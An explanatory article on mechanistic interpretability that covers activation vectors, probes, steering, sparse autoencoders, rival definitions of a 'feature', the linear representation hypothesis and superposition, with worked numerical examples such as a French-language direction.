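# Features as directions in activation space: what it means for a neural network to represent a property

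## Activations, weights and directions

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. In a language model, the input numbers represent a piece of text, and the output numbers are scores for every word or word fragment that might come next. The steps are not written by hand but adjusted by a training procedure over many examples until the output is good, so the resulting program works but is hard for engineers to read. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such programs work internally.

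Researchers say that a network has features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that correspond to directions in the space of the network's internal numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features in this way. Much other work depends on it. For instance, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat forming such directions as the most basic of three kinds of understanding that a language model can have. Judging claims like this requires knowing what the numbers are and what "direction" means for them, which takes only multiplication and addition.

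### Vectors, weights and dot products

A network works in stages, the layers. For each input (in a language model, for each word or fragment of the input) a layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. Take a toy layer that produces three numbers, and suppose that for some input they are

$$a = (2, -1, 3).$$

Three numbers are the coordinates of a point, so we can draw this activation vector as an arrow from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, 3). The layer's activation space is the space of all vectors the layer could hold, with one dimension per number. Real layers often have thousands of dimensions, too many to draw, but the formulas for length and angle are the same as in three dimensions.

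Weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed when the model runs. Activations, by contrast, are new for every input. The two meet in the dot product: multiply each activation by the matching weight and add up the results. With the weights $w = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$,

$$w \cdot a = 0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6.$$

A neuron takes a dot product like this one, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With a bias of −3, the neuron's output here is 0.6. With a bias of −4, the sum is −0.4 and the output is zero, so the bias sets a threshold. In a layer, many neurons do this in parallel, each with its own weights. These weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per neuron, and $Wa$ is shorthand for taking all the dot products at once.

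Geometrically, the dot product measures how far $a$ extends in the direction of $w$, here 3.6 units, because $w$ has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Adding five copies of $w$ to $a$ gives (5, −1, 7), whose dot product with $w$ is 8.6, or 5 more than before. Adding any multiple of (0.8, 0, −0.6) to $a$ instead leaves the dot product at 3.6, because that vector is at right angles to $w$. This is why a single list of numbers can carry several quantities at once, along directions at right angles to each other, without mixing them up.

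A sum of vectors, each multiplied by some number, is a linear combination. The vector $a$ is itself one:

$$a = 2\,(1,0,0) - 1\,(0,1,0) + 3\,(0,0,1).$$

The three vectors on the right are the axes of the space. If the three numbers in $a$ are the outputs of three neurons, each axis corresponds to one neuron, and a dot product with (0, 1, 0) returns the second neuron's output, −1. The direction $w$ mixes the first and third neurons, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. There are infinitely many such mixes, and a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will miss any quantity that lies along one of them.

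### Inside a transformer

The usual design for a language model is the transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. From then on every token has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each component of the model adds something to it. If $x_l$ is a token's vector before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is whatever that layer computes, then

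$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this literature, "reading" from the stream means only multiplying it by a matrix of weights (a batch of dot products), and "writing" to it means only adding a vector. A vector that one component adds stays in the sum until another component adds something that cancels it. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

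Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed and determines what the head takes from a token's vector and in what form the head adds it to the stream at position $i$. The numbers $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes. They are usually called "attention weights", which is misleading because the head computes them from dot products between tokens, so they change with every input. Heads make the vector for "bank" differ between a text about loans and one about rivers.

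MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately, and they contain the neurons. Each neuron takes a dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies the nonlinear function, which gives its activation $n_u$. It then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. The whole layer therefore adds a linear combination,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u ,$$

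in which the vectors never change and only the amounts do. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Attention and MLP layers usually work on a rescaled copy of the stream, a detail (layer normalisation) that matters little here.

The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final activation vector with a token's weight vector is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the final vector is a sum of everything the components added, so each score is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer. One can therefore list how much each of them contributed directly to the score for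 "Paris".

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value immediately after a nonlinear function, and call values elsewhere, including those in the residual stream, "dimensions" or "units". The distinction matters because the nonlinear function inside an MLP layer acts on each axis separately, so there is some reason to expect training to align a property with one of those axes. The residual stream has no such special axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that the model's behaviour would stay the same if one rotated the whole stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. There is therefore little reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything alone, and good reason to look at directions.

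Some newer models use several residual streams instead of one. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes four parallel streams per token, with learned mixing between them instead of plain addition. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), an analysis of such designs, most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to these models.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

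A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activation vectors without changing the network. To look for French, the researcher runs many texts through the model, stores the activation vector $x$ from some layer for each text with the label "French" or "not French", and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the French texts and negative for the others. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts not used for fitting. A linear probe also gives a direction, $w$, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two groups. High accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the information.

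Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

at some layer, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered vector. A simple way to get $v$ is the difference of means: average the activation vectors over texts that have the property, average them over texts that lack it, and subtract. Ferrando and colleagues mention the case of sentiment, where subtracting a multiple of a "positive sentiment" direction is enough to turn the generated text negative.

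Both of these start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activation vectors alone. It is a second, separate network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set, in two steps that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

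$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$. The decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$, which is a linear combination of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ plus a constant. Those columns are the learned directions, and each number in $f$ says how much of one of them to use. In the common version, training minimises

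$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| ,$$

so the autoencoder pays for errors and also for every direction it switches on, and most of $f$ ends up at zero. The list is longer than the activation vector because networks may store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). Researchers then look at the texts on which a given $f_i$ is largest and try to say what they have in common. Whether the directions an autoencoder learns are the ones the network itself works with is a matter of dispute.

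### A direction for French

Researchers have applied all three tools to the same property, the language of a text. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests methods for changing the language in which a model answers, and French is one of its 32 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper averaged the residual stream over 10 million tokens of each language, subtracted one average from another and scaled the difference to length 1. It then added the resulting French vector while the model answered 70 questions in each of the 32 languages. The score combines the share of answers in French with another language model's rating of whether they addressed the question. At the best layer and strength, the French vector scored 96.4 out of 100, compared with 66.8 for an English instruction in the prompt to answer in French.

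So there is a direction for French, or at least a vector that reliably produces it, but the same experiments yield others. Steering with a linear probe's weight vector instead of the difference of means scored 89.7 for French. For Arabic, the probe's vector scored 14.5, against 88.8 for the difference of means, although linear probes identified the language of a text with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. A direction that separates two groups of texts almost perfectly can therefore work poorly when added to the activations. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that this may be because the probes fitted peculiarities of their training data.

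Sparse autoencoders give another set of candidate directions. Deng and colleagues searched for learned directions with a much higher average value on one language than on nine others, and found some for French. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, the second-best direction for French was also one of the two best for Spanish. A French noun also had a lower "French" value at the end of a Spanish sentence than when it stood alone. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such directions, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B whose machine-written label describes a narrower property than being in French. According to the label, the direction responds to French word fragments, especially those with accents.

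In some models, a single neuron's axis comes close to representing one property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an MLP neuron in the Pythia family of language models that is active on French text and almost nowhere else. It also responds to French names in texts in other languages, and they note that proving the neuron represents French would first require a definition of French.

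The French direction also has no single obvious origin inside the model. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the dot product of each earlier component's output with the French direction shows how much that component contributed to it. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an autoencoder's French direction in layers 30 to 33 and found no dominant contributor.

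"The French feature" could therefore refer to the property of being in French, a narrower property such as being a French word, or one of several vectors that different methods return. If the network has such a feature, later components must be able to read it through their fixed weights, which are not labelled "French". A researcher who has found a direction still has to determine whether the network uses it or whether only a probe can detect it.

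## What the word "feature" means

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic proposed three definitions of "feature" without committing to any. They wanted one word for everything that neurons and directions seemed to respond to. In image models, this included curves, dog heads, cars, emotions and famous people. Examples from language models included a male–female direction between words, and neurons that distinguish uses of the same word in different languages, such as "die" in English and German.

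Three example properties help to compare the definitions. The first is the presence of a curve in an image, which neurons called curve detectors respond to. The second is whether the number of letters in a text is divisible by seven. The third is a chemical structure that helps predict how a protein folds but that chemists have no word for.

### Three definitions from 2022

The broadest definition, which Elhage and colleagues credit to 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, counts any function of the input as a feature. A function here is any rule that assigns a number to every possible input, so all three properties qualify. "Good dog" has seven letters and "Good dogs" has eight, so the letter-count function returns 1 for one phrase and 0 for the other. This difference doesn't affect what either phrase is about, but under this definition the letter count is as much a feature as being in French.

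Elhage and colleagues object to this definition because it also lets in mixtures. Let $c$ measure how much cat there is in an image and $k$ how much car. Their sum $s = c + k$ and their difference $d = c - k$ are functions of the input too, and

$$c = \frac{s + d}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{s - d}{2}.$$

Anyone who has $s$ and $d$ can therefore work out $c$ and $k$, so the two pairs contain the same information. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless think that cat and car are features and the other two are mixtures, because the properties they have in mind form reliably across models and seem basic to reasoning about the data. A definition that accepts every function can't distinguish the pairs this way, but sparsity can, at least in this example. For an image with a cat and no car, $k$ is zero, but $s$ and $d$ are both nonzero. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises each active direction, so it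 would tend to favour cat and car.

A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. Curves meet this definition. Elhage and colleagues reject it because it could exclude an important structure discovered by AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, if people did not understand the structure at first. It would also be odd for the structure to become a feature when chemists worked it out, although no weight in the network had changed. The definition includes the letter count, since a child can check it. One could reply that a property can be easy to state without being a real concept, but then the definition must include an account of what a concept is.

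Many researchers use this definition anyway. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Antibodies are proteins, so the AlphaFold objection applies especially strongly to this paper.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a different definition in mind, which refers to large networks. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network will reliably have a dedicated neuron. More formally, a property $P$ is a feature if

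$$\text{there is a size } N \text{ such that networks larger than } N \text{ reliably have a neuron for } P.$$

The size $N$ can be different for each property. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that features differ in importance, meaning how much errors about them increase the training loss. But they expect even arbitrarily large networks to keep many features in superposition, so there may be no size at which every feature has its own neuron.

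Curves qualify, because curve detectors appear in a range of vision models above some minimal size. The protein structure qualifies if it is useful enough, whether or not it has a name. The letter count presumably does not qualify for an ordinary language model, because it hardly helps to predict the next word. But a network trained to detect whether letter counts are divisible by seven might well have a neuron for this property, so the definition needs to specify the training task. The neuron for French that Gurnee and colleagues found in the Pythia models is some evidence that French qualifies.

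Researchers can rarely apply this definition. They know most features only from superposition, or only suspect that they exist, and in those cases the definition refers to a larger network that nobody has trained. Elhage and colleagues concede this, and they also call the definition "slightly circular". They do not explain why, but recognising a neuron as dedicated to representing a property requires already knowing what it is for a network to represent something.

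The problem does not arise in the experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition", because the researchers made the features themselves. They generated lists of random numbers, most of them zero, and trained a small network to compress each list and then rebuild it, for instance from 20 numbers to 5 and back. They call each number a "feature" because they imagine it as a neuron in a larger network, but nobody has such a list for a real language model.

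Elhage and colleagues say that they are not very attached to the large-network definition and that settling on any definition too early would probably be a mistake. They cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians revise their definitions in response to counterexamples. Their caution seems reasonable for a field that had many striking examples and little theory. But in 2025, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues still wrote in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that mechanistic interpretability (the effort to reverse-engineer networks) lacks a theoretical framework for defining features formally.

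### A causal definition

All three of these definitions are about properties of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, defines a feature as something in the network. It first defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, but the concept of a financial institution stays the same wherever it occurs. A concept need not have a description in human language.

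A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to," the presence or expression of that concept. For the concept of blue, the structure's activation must predict where blue comes up in the text, and raising or suppressing that activation must shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. The structure may be a direction, but the definition also allows for curved surfaces and other shapes.

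A curve detector meets this definition if changing its activation also changes how the network handles curves. The letter count does not meet it in an ordinary language model unless some of the model's behaviour depends on the count, even if a probe can recover it from the activations. The protein structure meets it in principle, but this is hard to test, because showing that an activation predicts a concept requires examples with and without the concept, and researchers can't easily sort examples by a concept that nobody can state. Barez and colleagues are slightly inconsistent, because shortly before the definition they use "feature" for any model representation of a human-interpretable concept, just after saying that concepts need not be interpretable.

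In *CLaS-Bench*, the probe's vector for Arabic predicts the language very well but has very little effect when used for steering. Because of the causal condition, it only weakly qualifies as a feature in Barez and colleagues' sense.

The causal condition also has drawbacks. It excludes information that is present in the activations but not used by the network. Since researchers can only test some behaviours, a structure that matters in rare situations will look irrelevant until someone tries the right input. The definition also doesn't exclude mixtures of concepts. A direction for "cat or car" might predict the presence of either and influence what the model does with both, so whether it counts as a feature depends on whether "cat or car" is one distinct concept.

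Barez and colleagues also warn that a structure that passes both tests may not be the only one representing the property. Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. The model may also represent refusal in other layers and other forms that nobody has found, so it would be wrong to call this direction *the* refusal feature.

By contrast, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of activation space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), possibly after a change of coordinates. Showing that a feature means something requires separate evidence. This definition is as permissive about the inside of the network as "any function" is about the input, so even a random direction counts as a feature. The advantage is that calling something a feature doesn't imply that anyone has shown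 what it does.

### Neurons, directions, autoencoder units and circuit nodes

Even researchers who agree that a feature is something inside the network often use the word for different things. Joshi and colleagues list four of these things, each a part of a network's computation that a researcher can intervene on.

| What people call a feature | What it is | Its value on an input |
| --- | --- | --- |
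| Neuron | One axis of the activation space | The neuron's activation |
| Direction | A vector $v$ in activation space | The dot product $v \cdot x$ with the activation vector |
| Autoencoder unit | One entry in the long list that a sparse autoencoder computes, with its learned direction | That entry, $f_i$ |
| Circuit node | A part of a subnetwork that researchers have found to produce some behaviour | The value of the neuron, direction or unit at that node |

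The order of these meanings is partly historical. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work often focused on single neurons, and researchers looked elsewhere because a network may spread a property over many neurons. Joshi and colleagues say the autoencoder unit is now the dominant meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts it as the "technical meaning" of the word and treats the relation between these units and human concepts as an open question. Its title suggests why, since a unit labelled "coffee" may also respond to coffins.

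The choice of definition affects even simple questions, such as how many features a layer with 1,000 neurons has. If features are neurons, there are 1,000. If every direction counts as a feature, there are infinitely many. If features are autoencoder units, the number depends on how large an autoencoder the researcher trained. If they are circuit nodes, it depends on which behaviour the researcher wanted to explain. None of these numbers estimates how many properties of the input the layer represents, which is probably what someone asking the question wants to know.

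### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that much of the confusion comes from using "feature" for two different things. Williams quotes the sentence "Features are connected by weights" from an influential 2020 article on vision models by Olah and colleagues. The features in that sentence must be parts of the network, because weights connect nothing else. Elsewhere, the same article describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are features of the picture.

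Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is the thing or property it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the vehicle could be a direction in activation space, and the content could be the text being in French.

*Toy Models of Superposition* mostly uses "feature" for the content being represented, but Williams points out that it also switches between meanings. Its large-network definition says that features are properties of the input, then gives curve detectors as an example, although a curve detector is a neuron and the property it detects is the presence of a curve. The same ambiguity appears in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which defines features as directions in activation space that correspond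 to interpretable concepts, and adds in the next sentence that individual neurons or combinations of neurons may represent them. Neurons do not represent directions, so "features" in that second sentence must refer to the concepts.

Some disagreements go away when people say whether "feature" means a property of the input or the network's representation of that property. One is whether features are linear. Elhage and colleagues think the properties are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, you can't determine whether a picture contains a dog from a weighted sum of its pixel values. They take the step from the properties to the activation vector to be linear. Someone who objects that "dog" is far too complicated to be a linear function of the input is right, but that doesn't contradict their claim about how the network represents it.

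Another question is whether two networks can have the same feature. They can represent the same property, but their directions can't be matched by comparing coordinates, and their activation spaces may also differ in their number of dimensions. Within a single model, the rotation described earlier changes the coordinates of every direction without changing the model's behaviour. Whether the rotation changes the features depends on whether "feature" means the direction or the property it represents.

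The distinction also clarifies the French examples. The difference-of-means vector and the probe's vector are rival candidates for the vehicle of the same proposed content. The autoencoder unit for French word fragments with accents differs in content too, since a text can be in French without having an accent in every word. Evidence about the vehicle may leave the content open, and vice versa. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the question of what models represent (facts about the world, say, or only patterns of words) from the question of whether the vehicles are neurons or other directions. Finding a neuron that responds to dogs helps with the second question, but the neuron might be responding to anything that looks fluffy.

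Similarly, one could accept both the 2022 and 2026 definitions, because the large-network definition is about which properties are suitable contents for a representation, and the causal definition is about which structures are vehicles for those contents.

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a single unit is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Both vehicles and contents become finer, so distinguishing between them does not determine which version is correct. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct version. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real level, and on this view researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them explain, predict and intervene. Joshi and colleagues warn that judging by usefulness alone can become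 an excuse for vagueness if researchers choose easy tests.

A commenter on Williams's post thought that the ambiguity between the world and the model was less confusing than a subtler one, between features that researchers find from local statistics and features that they find from their effect on the whole computation. The standard training objective for a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure effects on the network's output, so a unit can score well on it and still have no effect on that output. The causal definition of a feature helps with this second ambiguity, but separating vehicle from content does not.

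### A working definition

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper about how networks lose old abilities when they learn new ones, avoids much of this trouble by using three terms. A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. A feature vector is the direction and strength with which the layer encodes that pattern, and a feature activation is a number that measures how strongly the pattern is present in a given input.

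From here on, a "feature" is a property that varies from input to input, together with the structure in activation space, usually a direction, that carries it. On each input, a feature has a value, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation vector. For French in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the property is that the text is in French, a candidate for the structure is the difference-of-means vector at one layer, and the value is the dot product of that vector with a token's activation vector.

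The property and the value need separate names because they don't always match. When Deng and colleagues put a French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the noun was still French, but its "French" value fell. The structure is also specific to one place in one network, so a property that two layers carry along different directions has two structures.

A property can be part of a feature even if people have no word for it, as with the protein structure. Every text has a letter count, but the count is part of a feature of a particular network only if something in that network's activations carries it. "Carries" is deliberately weaker than the causal condition in Barez and colleagues' definition. If a feature had to be used by definition, a network could not have a feature and ignore it, and whether networks do that should be settled by experiment. Whether the structure in the activations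 also counts as a vehicle, with the property as its content, depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another.

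## How a direction carries a feature

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network carries features by adding vectors. Each feature $i$ has a fixed write direction $v_i$, and the activation vector for an input is

$$x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_m v_m + r .$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on that input, $m$ is the number of features, and $r$ is the remainder those features leave out. Suppose a layer with three numbers represents "in French" along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "is a question" along (0, 1, 0). If both features have a value of 2 for a French question, they contribute (1.2, 2, 1.6) to its activation vector. For an English question, they contribute only (0, 2, 0).

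Only this last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. Computing the feature values from the input is usually non-linear, as with the dog in the picture, and a network can use the non-linear functions in all its earlier layers to do it.

Every activation vector fits the formula for some choice of directions, just as any list of three numbers is a linear combination of the three axes. The hypothesis has content only because the $f_i$ must be the values of particular properties across many inputs, with a small remainder. The same activations can therefore be linear for one list of properties and not for another. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an example from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from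 white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The colour of a piece depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. If each of these is +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the formula, pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it combines two claims. The first is that each feature has a single direction. The second, which Olah thinks matters much more, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He splits this linear behaviour into two conditions.

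He calls one of them "composition as addition", meaning that when several features are present, their vectors add up. Twenty yes-or-no properties then need only 20 write directions. Without addition, each combination of properties would need its own unrelated vector, $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) in all, and a researcher who knew the vectors for French texts and for questions would still know nothing about the vector for French questions.

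The other condition, "intensity as scaling", is that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger but keeps its direction. If enthusiastic reviews moved the activation vector in a different direction from mildly positive ones, doubling a steering vector for mild approval would not produce enthusiasm. The scale doesn't have to start at the zero vector, because a constant (a bias) can shift the starting point for all features.

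A feature that needs several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, can satisfy both conditions. Olah expects that most interpretability work could accommodate such features with little change, but that a failure of addition or scaling would reopen questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights. He also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not confident that this belonged in the definition. Including this requirement greatly changes how many features fit into a layer.

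### Word-vector arithmetic

The idea goes back to work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between these vectors seemed to have meanings. The best-known example is

$$e(\text{king}) - e(\text{man}) + e(\text{woman}) \approx e(\text{queen}),$$

where $e$ stands for a word's vector. Addition would explain this. If the vector for "king" is a royal part plus a male part, then subtracting "man" and adding "woman" replaces the male part with a female one and leaves the royal part alone.

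Researchers turned this into a test with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The answer is the word whose vector is closest in direction to $e(b) - e(a) + e(c)$. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, answered 75% of the questions in the usual test set correctly. On BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016, its accuracy was below 30%. Both tests used the same kind of vectors, so the difference must come largely from which words and relations the questions covered, and "king" and "queen" were a favourable example.

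Results like this count against the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, but are little evidence against the weak form, that some are. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant. They prefer claims about one feature in one layer of one model, tested on a stated set of data. By their count, 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but five of them since 2023, and many assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

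### When single neurons are meaningful

A direction can point anywhere, so it need not line up with a single neuron. We have no reason to expect such alignment in word vectors or the residual stream, because rotating the vectors and adjusting the next weights to match does not change what the model computes.

This argument fails where a non-linear function acts on each number separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotation has changed the result, so the axes matter. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

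Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that a layer carries its features along perpendicular directions that lie between the axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with two features on two axes. Rotating both write directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each feature affects both neurons. This makes the neurons hard to interpret, even though the layer has as many neurons as features. The directions are still perpendicular, so a dot product with either one recovers its feature exactly.

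Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them, and that training may then leave them there. The explanation that has attracted the most attention is superposition, in which a layer has more features than dimensions, so they cannot all have perpendicular directions.

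### Three features in a plane

A small example shows how superposition can work. Take an activation space with two dimensions and three features, whose write directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The dot product of any two write directions is −0.5. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's write direction, passed through a ReLU.

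| Feature values | Activation vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the dot products for the other two should be zero but are negative. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the reading is exact. With two features active, each reduces the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. With all three equally active, the vectors cancel, giving the same result as an input with no features.

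No method can recover the values when all three features are active, but when only two are, the activation vector still determines them, as long as we know that at most two features are active at a time. One way to recover them is to subtract the lowest of the three dot products from all of them and multiply by two thirds. For the second row, this turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. But computing any one value this way requires comparing all three dot products, which a single neuron cannot do in one step.

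### The toy-model experiment

Whether training would ever arrive at such an arrangement is an empirical matter, and Elhage and colleagues tested it on the made-up lists of numbers described earlier. Their network compresses a list $f$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then rebuilds it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

The network uses the columns of $W$ as both write and read directions. Each number in $f$ is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, with more weight on the features the researchers designated as more important.

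With five features and two dimensions, how the network represented the features depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

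Sparsity matters because, when the ReLU can remove the remaining errors, features disturb each other's values only when they are active together. If five independent features are each zero 80% of the time, two or more are active on about 26% of inputs. At 90% sparsity, this falls to about 8%. Elhage and colleagues show that when only one feature is active, a ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias $b$ can remove small positive interference too.

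Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension, with $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A ReLU applied to $h$ returns $f_1$, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ returns $f_2$, except when both features are 1 and cancel. The total expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ if the dimension represents only one feature and the other is always guessed to be 0. At $p = 0.05$, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Without the ReLU, however, the best linear function of $h$ explains only half the variance of each feature, however small $p$ is. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network represents and that a ReLU neuron can recover almost perfectly.

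The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, which was an open question before 2022. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the features and made them sparse and, in most runs, independent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

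### How many features fit

In principle, a single number of unlimited precision could encode any amount of information in its decimal places, so it only makes sense to ask about capacity after specifying how the features will be read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore splits the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature values times write directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some read direction recovers each value to within an error $\varepsilon$.

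Let $d$ be the number of dimensions, $m$ the number of features, and $k$ the largest number that can be active on one input. If any method of reading is allowed, older results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". For reading with dot products, Garg and colleagues prove that

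$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log m\right)$$

is enough, and that one needs at least

$$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ marks a lower bound and the constants depend on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound requires $m$ to be large compared with $k$.

The upper bound follows from a short calculation. If the write directions have length 1 and also serve as read directions, then

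$$v_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is the interference from other features. It has at most $k$ non-zero terms, so if feature values lie between −1 and 1 and every overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, the total error is below $\varepsilon$. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions with such small overlaps. Garg and colleagues obtain them by choosing every coordinate at random to be $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, this works for

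$$d = \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2 \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

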